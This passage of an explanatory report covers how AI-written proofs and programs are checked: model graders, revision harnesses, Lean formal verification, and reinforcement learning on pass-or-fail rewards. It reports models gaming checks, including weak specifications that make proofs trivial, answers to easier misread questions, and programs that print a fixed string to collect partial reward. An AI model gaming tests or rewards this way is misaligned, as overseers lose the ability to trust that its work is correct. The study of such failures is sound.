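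The judges passed any proof that would earn at least 5 marks out of 7. Their instructions listed slips for which a proof should lose only one mark, such as an easily fixed miscalculation or a missed edge case that is easy to settle. Many near misses therefore count as correct, so the corpus is better evidence about serious errors than about small ones.

The prompt included an instruction to flag any uncertain step. But of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 produced 109 of those.

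Dekoninck and colleagues took solutions to 112 problems with a final answer, kept only those that reached the right answer, and had judges check the reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores for final answers. Requiring a valid proof too lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems and most common in geometry. A method that selects by final answer, such as majority voting, would not have rejected any of these invalid proofs, because their final answers were correct.

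The next table shows how often model graders agreed with the human verdict on about 290 proofs. The last column covers a separate set of 560 solutions to undergraduate problems.

| Grader | One attempt | Majority of five | Undergraduate, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human judge | 90.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% | 83.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% | 70.9% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 75.0% |
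| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% | 83.8% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% | – |
| Mostly random guessing | 53.2% | – | – |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about 3 to 5 points. Dekoninck and colleagues trained OPC-R1-8B, a small open model, on 1,733 of the corpus's graded proofs, which raised its single-attempt accuracy from 70.7%.

The best graders agreed with a judge about as often as two judges agreed with each other. This result isn't directly comparable to a false acceptance rate of 38%, because the graders did not have to catch near misses that the judges let through. Accuracy also counts wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances.

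The third column shows directly how much repeated checks depend on one another. If Gemini's errors had been independent from one attempt to the next, a majority of five would have been right 97.5% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the human verdicts are also wrong, which would lower the expected agreement with them to about 94%, but the actual agreement was 88.1%. For o3, four extra attempts added about one percentage point.

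Three of the four models that graded their own proofs were also less accurate on those proofs than overall. Gemini's accuracy was 79.4% on its own proofs and 85.4% overall, and o3's was 76.9% and 83.1%. The gap was smaller for o4-mini, and Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate on its own proofs. The margins of error are about 5 points, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive.

Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then choose one. Without selection, 26% of its proofs were correct. This rose to about 36% when the model labelled each proof correct or incorrect and returned one it had labelled correct, and also when it scored each proof out of 7 and returned the one with the highest score. Comparing the proofs in pairs raised it to 47%.

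The pairwise method came in two versions. A knockout tournament between eight proofs takes seven comparisons. A full round robin takes 28, and then gives each proof a rating *r* so that the results fit the formula

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(rⱼ − rᵢ))

The method selects the proof with the highest rating. Comparing every pair of proofs in a round robin scored only about 3 points higher than a knockout tournament and required four times as many comparisons. Grading proofs individually stopped improving results after about five samples, while ranking them was still improving results at eight. On the full set of 152 problems, ranking raised the score by 17 points.

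Ties may explain part of the difference. A grader that labels five of the eight proofs correct has no basis for choosing among them. Comparing the proofs breaks the tie, and if two contradict each other at some step, at least one must be wrong, so the grader can look for an error there. But if all eight proofs are wrong, the winner is wrong too. Even with ranking, more than half of the chosen proofs were invalid, so winning the tournament is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

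A known final answer makes selection much easier. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) first discard solutions with the wrong answer, then ask a model whether the remaining ones justify every step. On 200 solutions, this filter was 93.5% accurate. Discarding the wrong answers raises *p* before grading begins. But this works only when the answer is already known, and a theorem to be proved usually has no final answer to check.

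### A draft, check and revise loop

Selection can only return an answer the model has already written. If every sample has a small gap, none of the choices is correct, but fixing a gap may be easy. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a system that fixes such gaps by using a single model as both writer and checker.

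1. **Draft.** The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for complete rigour, and for partial results instead of a guess if the model cannot finish.
2. **Improve.** The model reviews its own draft and continues working on it.
3. **Check.** Under a different prompt, the model goes through the proof step by step and lists the faults without trying to repair them.
4. **Review the list.** The model deletes complaints that are mistaken. This step is optional.
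5. **Revise.** The model corrects the proof, or rewrites a passage more clearly if it disagrees with a complaint. The new version goes back to step 3.
6. **Accept or reject.** The harness accepts a proof only if it passes five checks out of five, and gives up if serious faults keep appearing. The whole process can then start again with a new draft.

The checker sorts faults into two classes. A *critical error* breaks the logic, such as concluding that A − C > B − D because A > B and C > D. This fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, since 2 is not greater than 3. A *justification gap* is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument, such as swapping a limit and an integral without proving uniform convergence. The checker skips everything that depends on a critical error, but it treats a step with a justification gap as true and continues checking.

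The harness solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang compare this with MathArena's tests, in which each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked its own best for human grading.

| Model | Best of 32, share of marks | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
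| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

Huang and Yang give the harness's accuracy as 85.7%, which matches five full solutions and one mark for the sixth. Their main evidence is the proofs, which they published in full. MathArena's own test is stronger evidence. MathArena ran the public code with Gemini on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code's release. The harness scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

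Some of this gain probably comes from extra thinking time rather than from correcting errors. Gemini can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per reply, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. If a problem needs twice that, even many single drafts are unlikely to solve it. The second step gives the model another 32,768 tokens, and Huang and Yang saw clear improvements there before any formal check.

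The rest comes from near misses. Imagine 100 drafts, of which 5 are correct, 15 are near misses and 80 are far misses. Selection can find only the 5 correct drafts. If each round of revision repairs 60% of the remaining near misses, 19 drafts are correct after three rounds. A proof approved once by the grader with *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.38 would then have a 37% chance of being correct, up from 12%. In this example, revision doesn't help the 80 far misses unless the model abandons its approach, which amounts to writing a new draft.

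An accepted proof takes at least seven calls to the model: a draft, an improvement and five checks. With Gemini, those calls use up to about 229,000 reasoning tokens, and each round of revision can add as many as three more calls. Writing 32 drafts could use over a million tokens, so a run that succeeds quickly may be cheaper than best-of-32. But Huang and Yang ran the process as many times as they needed, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better on the same budget. Their first solutions to two problems also relied on hints to try induction and analytic geometry. The harness later solved both without hints, but at a higher cost.

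A harness adds less when the model already checks its own work well. In First Proof's second batch, the best system used a council of what Nature calls "all three major chatbots" to vet or improve its answers, but it passed on only one more problem than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness. In the third batch, one harness built partly on GPT-6 Astra did worse than Astra alone.

### When revision polishes an error

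The harness failed on Problem 6 of the IMO with all three models. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column.

Gemini correctly showed that 4,048 tiles are enough, which is 2*n* − 2 for a grid of side *n*. It then tried to prove that no smaller number works. Its proof assumed that every tile lies either entirely to the left of the uncovered squares in its rows or entirely to the right. A 4 × 4 grid shows that this is false (each letter is a tile and each dot an uncovered square):

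```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Tile C is to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third. This arrangement uses five tiles, one fewer than the six given by 2*n* − 2. The correct answer for the full grid is 2,112, so Gemini's attempted proof was of a false claim, and no revision could have made it work.

A revision loop can easily make such a proof harder to deal with. If the checker classes a false step as a justification gap, it treats the step as true and flags only the argument for it. The model then writes a more convincing argument for the same false step. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* reports that models often write elegant-looking but incorrect proofs when they fail to solve a problem, so smoother text is no sign that revision is working.

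Huang and Yang say that their checker seldom misses critical errors, and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it missed. They base this on long experience with it, not measurements. The Open Proof Corpus gives some reason for doubt, since having the same grader try again corrected few of its errors, and most models graded their own proofs less accurately. Huang and Yang also ran Gemini and Grok-4 at a temperature of 0.1, which tends to make repeated checks more alike.

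Every revision also gives a wrong proof another chance to pass. If five checks were independent and each accepted 38% of wrong proofs, a wrong proof would pass all five only 0.8% of the time. But after 20 revisions that leave the proof wrong, each checked afresh, the chance that at least one version has passed is about 15%. The version that passes may just be the one whose error is hardest to detect. Limiting the number of revisions and then starting again from a new draft reduces this risk, but it abandons some proofs that one more repair would have fixed.

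## Proof assistants and formally verified programs

When a language model checks its own revisions, it may mistakenly accept a wrong proof, and each new version gives it another chance to do so. A proof assistant such as Lean removes that risk almost entirely, because it accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules of logic. But it checks the proof against a statement written in the assistant's formal language, and that statement may not mean what its author intended.

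### How Lean checks a proof

This Lean theorem is that if *a* ≤ *b* and *b* < *c*, then *a* < *c*:

```lean
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : b < c) : a < c :=
  Nat.lt_of_le_of_lt h₁ h₂
```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement. `Nat` is the type of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and `h₁` and `h₂` name the two assumptions. The second line is the *proof term*, which applies a library theorem to the assumptions, much as a program applies a function to inputs.

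In Lean, every statement is a type, like "number" or "list" in ordinary programming, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. One library theorem, for example, takes a proof of *x* ≤ *y* and a proof of *y* < *z*, and returns a proof of *x* < *z*. Lean computes the type of the whole proof and accepts it if that type matches the statement.

A small part of Lean called the *kernel* makes this final check. People usually build long proof terms with *tactics*, commands such as `omega` for simple arithmetic, instead of writing them by hand. A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the finished term. Proofs also draw on Mathlib, a volunteer-maintained library. Liu (2026) says in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that it covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a substantial amount of graduate mathematics.

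In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, and Lean records that the theorem depends on an extra axiom. A command lists the axioms behind any theorem, and ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard ones. Someone who checks only that the file compiles could therefore miss the missing proof, which this command would show.

The kernel is software too, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so people can check a proof with more than one, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

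### From an error message to a repair

Suppose a model writes `Nat.lt_of_lt_of_le` in the proof above. That theorem exists, but it takes a strict inequality first and a weak one second. Lean rejects the proof and reports that `h₁` has type `a ≤ b` where the theorem requires `a < …`. Restoring the original theorem fixes the proof. A reader could easily miss this slip in an ordinary written proof.

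The error message shows where the proof fails but not how much must change to fix it. If the second assumption were only *b* ≤ *c*, Lean would print the same error about `h₁`, but no other theorem could complete the proof, because the claim is false when all three numbers are equal.

Many provers built on language models use these messages in a loop.

1. **State.** Someone fixes the formal statement, and the harness stops the model from changing it.
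2. **Draft.** The model writes a proof, often as a chain of lemmas with `sorry` for the parts it has not yet proved.
3. **Compile.** Lean lists each error with its line, the assumptions available there and what remains to be proved.
4. **Repair.** The model edits the faulty lemma, splits it into smaller ones or abandons the plan. The new draft goes back to step 3.
5. **Accept.** The harness accepts the proof only if it has no errors, no `sorry` and no extra axioms.

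The first step is important because adding an assumption is often the easiest way to finish a proof that is stuck.

Lean almost never accepts an incorrect proof of the formal statement. Even if only one sample in 1,000 is correct, an accepted proof is almost certainly right, so it can make sense to draw thousands of samples from a model that almost always fails.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned through reinforcement learning to search for Lean proofs. In such systems, a trained network suggests which tactic to try next, which narrows the search through a huge tree of possible proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, in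 geometry. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that the combined result was equivalent to a silver medal.

By 2026, provers were working on research mathematics. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) covers LeanMarathon, a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers, with no `sorry` in the result, in three runs that its developers describe as autonomous. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, ranks systems on hard formalisation problems in its *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, where Axiom Prover leads with 264 solved. Outside participants submit the solutions, so the total doesn't show how many attempts each one took.

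### A verified program that does not sort

Lean can also check a proof that a program meets its specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program asks only for a list in increasing order:

```lean
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

Suppose a sorting program returns an empty list for every input, and its specification requires only that the output be in order. Lean will accept a proof that the program meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. The specification should also require the output to contain the input's numbers, but the obvious ways to add that requirement can fall short too.

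| Specification | A program that meets it | Output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| In order | Return an empty list | Nothing |
| In order, same length as the input | Return all zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same set of values | Drop repeated values | 1, 3 |
| In order, same length and same set of values | Drop repeats, then add copies of the smallest value | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | Sort correctly | 1, 3, 3 |

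The fourth specification is a near miss because it looks complete and fails only for lists with repeated values. One test on the list 3, 1, 3 would expose all four bad programs, so tests can find gaps in a formal specification even though they are only partial specifications themselves.

Even the last specification allows tied items to come out in any sequence, such as orders from the same day when a shop sorts by date. The specification also sets no time limit, so a program could meet it by trying every arrangement until it finds one in order, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

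A model that writes both the specification and the proof can make the proof trivial by writing a weak specification. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of verified programming in Lean, therefore treats code, specification and proof as three tasks that researchers can score separately or in combination. It criticises the earlier Dafny-Synthesis and Clover for merging specification and proof into one task. Suppose a model writes a sorting program that always returns an empty list, and proves that it meets a specification requiring only that the output be sorted. Scored separately, it would fail on code and specification but pass on proof. A model that wrote a correct sort and a full specification but could not prove that the program met it would get the opposite result, though its program would be far more useful.

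Formal verification suits software whose requirements are already exact. Lean FRO cites work at Microsoft Research that uses Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in SymCrypt, a library in production use. Published standards define such algorithms step by step, but few businesses have described their own software nearly as precisely.

### When the formal theorem is not the intended one

Translating a theorem into Lean can also change its meaning. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0. The claim that *n* − 1 + 1 = *n* is true in ordinary arithmetic, but a direct translation for natural numbers is false in Lean, because 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1. Other translation errors make a hard theorem trivial. For instance, if the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean correctly accepts the proof.

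A system based on Gemini translated about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof's training. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that the system's first attempt at a translation succeeded 60% of the time. The rate of unfaithful translation may be lower than 40%, because some of the failures may have been statements that didn't compile. Unfaithful statements do limited harm in training, because a proof of the wrong theorem is still a valid proof, but they are much more serious for someone who wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true.

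Proof search can also make the problem worse, since it tends to succeed on statements that translation has made easier to prove. In a hypothetical case, suppose 60% of translations are faithful, and a prover can prove 10% of the faithful ones and 40% of the unfaithful ones. Only about 27% of the theorems it proves are then the intended ones, although every proof is valid.

One defence is to test the definitions on questions with known answers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, includes easier variants and special cases partly for this reason. If a prover disproves a variant that mathematicians know to be true, a definition is probably wrong. Such tests don't catch an error that affects only the main conjecture.

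In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu reports a dispute over whether the proof's formal statement faithfully expresses the informal one. More checking by the kernel can't settle that, because the kernel has no access to the informal statement.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented a formal statement, within Mathlib, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched his theorem to Mathlib's statement. That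 statement was written before the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.

The next day, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers ran several checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that no malicious code in the Lean files could interfere. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the five central theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got an identical proof file.

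### Right answers to the wrong question

Google DeepMind's study of its Aletheia agent shows how often a correct proof can fail to answer the question. Aletheia drafts, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

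| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the question as intended | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the question as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Sixty-three answers (31.5%) were technically correct, but about four in five of those answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. The same selection effect occurs with bad translations, because an agent that can't solve the real problem may still solve an easier one with nearly the same wording.

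The team did not grade the answers to the remaining 488 problems, which the verifier had rejected. If all of those answers were wrong, Aletheia passed a flawed answer on about 22% of the problems for which it had no correct proof, and the share would be higher if some were right.

Most of the misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning, because nobody had told Aletheia which conventions the database uses. "Convolution", for example, can mean combining terms whose positions add up to *n* or terms whose positions multiply to *n*. For *n* = 6, the first pairs position 2 with 4 and the second pairs it with 3. In other cases, the database or Erdős himself had left something out. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to Problem 75 as listed. The listing matched one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts explained that his wording there was flawed.

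Of the 13 answers to the intended questions, five were already in print and three were rediscoveries. The other five seemed new, though three solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues did not think any of the five was enough for a research paper on its own. They had once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they searched the literature.

Joseph Myers argued on Lean's discussion forum (Myers and Asher, 2026) that having AI systems formalise their own work could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would do little to show whether the results were interesting. Feng and colleagues go further and say that formal verification can't help with misread questions or overlooked earlier solutions.

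That seems too strong for misread questions. A Lean statement has to specify which convolution it uses, so an expert could spot the wrong one from a few lines, without reading the proof. This check would help only if the expert knew what Erdős had intended, and sometimes nobody is sure. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem was vague on the website when AI systems began to work on it. A prover called Aristotle produced a Lean proof, but people still had to decide which reading of the problem counted.

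### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's two large releases of mathematics in 2026 differed greatly in how much was formally checked. In August, OpenAI published ten results, all with Lean proofs, and accepted responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, which would be about 156 if each family has one main result.

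Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data, not polished papers. Seven weeks later, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of formalised results at about 42%.

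OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of one wrong sign. Retraction Watch explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that the other two used a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI withdrew the papers instead of correcting them, so the repair was probably not small, even though the error was a single sign. Some of the 14 other manuscripts that OpenAI revised at the same time are better candidates for near misses. The revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions.

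None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, but this is weak evidence that formalisation helped, because the three failures have a single cause and more than half of the main results had no Lean proof anyway. Lean's kernel is a better reason to trust the formalised results, because it would not have accepted the wrong sign.

Independent checking has been patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts related to his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that Lean has not checked.

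Liu describes a closer check of eleven OpenAI preprints with OSVerify, a tool from his own group. In OSVerify, one agent lists possible errors, and another judges whether each is real and how much it matters. The tool found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. If the repairs were small, these were eleven near misses that OpenAI's internal review had not caught. The preprints made prominent claims and were not a random sample, so the error rate may not apply to the rest.

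A tool like this takes much less work than a Lean proof but is much less reliable. In a test on solutions to First Proof problems, using a deliberately weak model, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid solutions and no more than 5% of the valid ones. A vote among 16 ordinary gradings by the same model rejected 36% of the invalid solutions. Stronger models should do better.

### What formalisation costs

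Until recently, formalising a new proof was too slow for most mathematicians. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* in August 2025 that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks, even when the library already has all the necessary concepts.

Models have made formalising proofs much faster. OpenAI says its model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 formalising and checking the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Formalising and checking therefore took about 16% of the total time. But the whole project reportedly cost $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel, according to ENTER.CO.

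Nearly all of the work is in writing the formal proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, yet one independent checker accepted it in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes.

A prover is also limited by what is in its library. Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny proportion of the research literature exists in Lean. Lean rejects references to missing theorems and uses of theorems that don't fit, which rules out the bad citations of First Proof's second batch. But it also rejects references to genuine results that nobody has formalised, so the prover must prove those from scratch. If a harness allowed such a result as an extra axiom, the proof would again depend on the citation being correct.

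Some proofs are only partly in Lean. On the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster also posted a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, without the external force that OpenAI's version had included. Their proof has a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. When Liu wrote about it later that month, they had not released the numerical part of the argument, and nobody had independently checked the proof.

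A proof that passes every check may still be of little use to a mathematician who wants to adapt its ideas. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is "exceedingly likely to be correct", but that no human understands it yet. Alpöge has acknowledged that the proof uses methods from outside his field that he does not fully understand.

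## Training on pass or fail instead of likelihood

Developers can use a verifier to filter finished answers, and they can also use its pass-or-fail results to train the model with reinforcement learning, so that it writes fewer wrong answers. This training requires a way to check whether an answer is right, but not a correct solution to imitate.

### From verdicts to an update

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 16, and the verifier scores each one 1 or 0. Training then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. GRPO, a widely used version, sets the size of each push with the formula

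advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four of 16 answers pass, the average is 0.25. Each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58.

A single pass or fail result doesn't show which token was wrong, but comparing many answers can. Take the 2,000-token proof that depends on one `<`, and suppose the model gets that symbol right half the time and everything else right. Every passing proof then has `<` where every failing one has `<=`, so training makes `<` more likely there. The words "hence" and "thus" are each as common in passing proofs as in failing ones, so the changes to their probabilities cancel out on average.

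Let *p* be the total probability the model gives to answers that pass. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular methods maximise an increasing function of *p*. Using the scores without rescaling them maximises *p* itself. GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of √*p*, and methods that imitate only the passing answers approximately maximise log *p*. All of these functions are highest when *p* is 1, so a flexible enough model at the optimum would write no near misses that the verifier can detect.

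### When almost nothing passes

A method that maximises *p* learns slowly from problems that the model rarely solves. The slope of log *p* is the slope of *p* divided by *p*, so

∇p = p × ∇log p

where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the model's parameters. Suppose a small change to the parameters would multiply the chance of success by 1.1. If *p* is 0.5, it rises by 0.05, but if *p* is 0.001, it rises by only 0.0001. The same relative improvement gives a signal 500 times weaker on the harder problem.

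The optimiser often gets no signal. When *p* is 0.001, a group of 16 answers contains no success with probability 0.999¹⁶, or about 98%. Every score in the group is then 0, as is the average, so every advantage is 0. The model would need to generate about 63 groups, or 1,000 answers, on average to get one group with a success. The advantages are also all 0 when every answer in a group passes.

One remedy is to give rare successes more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which divides the total update from passing answers by the number that passed instead of by the size of the group. *ANCORA* (2026) uses this weighting with groups of eight, so a lone success counts eight times as much as it would under the plain method.

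The idea comes from writing log *p* in terms of pass@k:

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Plain training on pass or fail keeps only the first term. MaxRL adds more terms as the group gets larger. The next table gives the weight each method puts on a change in *p*.

| Chance of success, p | Plain pass or fail | GRPO, very large groups | MaxRL, groups of 16 | Log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
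| 0.001 | 1 | 32 | 16 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The GRPO column overstates the weight GRPO gives to hard problems. With groups of 16, Davis and Recht's formula gives a weight of only about 4 at *p* = 0.001. GRPO also puts a lot of weight on problems the model has almost mastered.

Cross-entropy has the weighting in the last column. Wu and colleagues show that it acts like a reward of 1 divided by the probability the model gives the true next token, so it pushes hardest where that probability is lowest. It can do this because the training text supplies the true token. A model trained on pass-or-fail verdicts has to sample a correct answer by chance, and if no answer in a group passes, no weighting can help.

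The choice of function of *p* can matter because training stops long before the optimum. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer one function over another, since they all have the same optimum, but results differed in an image-labelling test where exact cross-entropy training was possible. The plain method made little progress from a low starting success rate, even with many samples, while MaxRL followed cross-entropy closely once the groups were large enough.

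All these methods need the model to succeed sometimes before training starts. Chen and colleagues note that researchers think methods like GRPO need some coverage after pretraining, but understand this requirement less well than the one for best-of-*n*.

### Partial credit

Partial credit gives the optimiser a training signal even when no answer passes. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of tests a program passes. A program that fails one test in ten scores 0.9, and the leap-year function that omits the century rule would score 0.9925 on a suite covering all 400 years.

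Suppose each program in a group of 16 is scored by the fraction of tests it passes. One passes every test, seven pass 90% of them, and eight pass 10%, so the average score is 0.51. The correct program is 0.49 above the average and each of the seven is 0.39 above it, so training makes those seven faulty programs more likely too, and almost as strongly. With pass-or-fail scoring, training would make only the correct program more likely.

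This pressure reverses once the weak programs disappear. If every program in the group scores either 1 or 0.9, those scoring 0.9 are below average, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are the same as under pass or fail. The main risk is therefore earlier in training, when partial credit may lead the model towards programs that pass many tests but can't be turned into correct ones.

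Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found that this happens often. They trained three models, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,521 programming problems, basing the reward either on pass or fail alone or on the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, models improved faster at first with this partial credit, but the advantage disappeared. Across four comparisons with pass-or-fail training, final pass@1 with partial credit ranged from 0.3 points higher to 2.2 points lower, and pass@16 was always lower, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

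They then examined 392 problems for which no program in the group passed every test. DeepSeek-R1 compared each failed program with a correct one and judged whether a small patch could fix it or whether it had a deeper fault, such as the wrong algorithm. These categories roughly match near and far misses. In 57.4% of the problems, partial credit made at least one far miss more likely and at least one near miss less likely. The exact percentage is uncertain because a model assigned the labels.

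In one of these problems, each entry of a grid must be replaced by the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied everything together and divided by each entry in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers grew so large that it ran out of time. Another program was closer to a correct solution but had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so it received a lower reward.

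The leap-year bugs showed that the number of tests a program fails is a poor guide to how large a repair it needs. Li and colleagues also measured how much a single update changed the likelihood of a known correct program. When no program in the group was fully correct, the likelihood barely changed, because the effects of different failed programs largely cancelled out.

A model can also learn to get partial credit without attempting the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a test in which a program received a reward of 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The models often wrote what they called a "draft" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". These models solved fewer problems than a model trained without the partial reward. A scheme in *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.6 to any program that runs and prints something, plus up to 0.4 for passing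 tests, so the same trick would receive a larger reward there.

### Scoring each attempt

Training on one verdict for a whole proof lowers the probability of every step in a failed proof, including 699 sound steps before a mistake at step 700. Scoring each step separately could avoid penalizing the sound ones, but this requires a verifier for single steps, and a valid step can still fail to bring the proof closer to completion.

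A related approach in programming lets the model revise its program several times and scores every version. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way in *Beyond Binary*, giving it up to four attempts per problem and the test results after each. Even with several attempts, 60–70% of the groups gave no training signal under pass-or-fail scoring.

They also found that the share of tests passed can mislead because it mostly measures easy tests. For 53% of the training problems, the untrained model already passed more than 90% of the tests at least four times in five. Their method, VeRPO, gives more weight to tests that the model's programs rarely pass, and less to tests that are similar in difficulty to many others. The table compares success rates on two sets of contest problems.

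| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, standard GRPO | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Share of tests passed, each attempt | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Reweighted tests, each attempt | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Pass or fail, VeRPO's version | 34.7% | 30.6% |
| Reweighted tests and pass or fail together | 40.4% | 33.1% |

Rewarding the unweighted share of tests passed did worse than pass or fail, as it tended to in Li and colleagues' experiments, while the reweighted score did better. Partial credit accounts for only part of the 8.8-point gain on Codeforces. VeRPO's version of pass or fail also scales the scores differently and favours solutions that need fewer attempts, and those changes alone added 3.1 points.

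Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight, and saw no improvement. Their models had only one attempt per problem. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested with one attempt, VeRPO beat pass-or-fail training by an average of only 1.3 points. Partial credit may be more useful when a model is shown which tests failed and can revise its program, though the two studies also used different weights, models and problems.

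Wang and colleagues got worse results when they scored each attempt with a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of pass or fail. Training with several attempts collapsed, and the result with one attempt was about 0.9 points lower than with pass-or-fail scoring.

### Starting with easier problems

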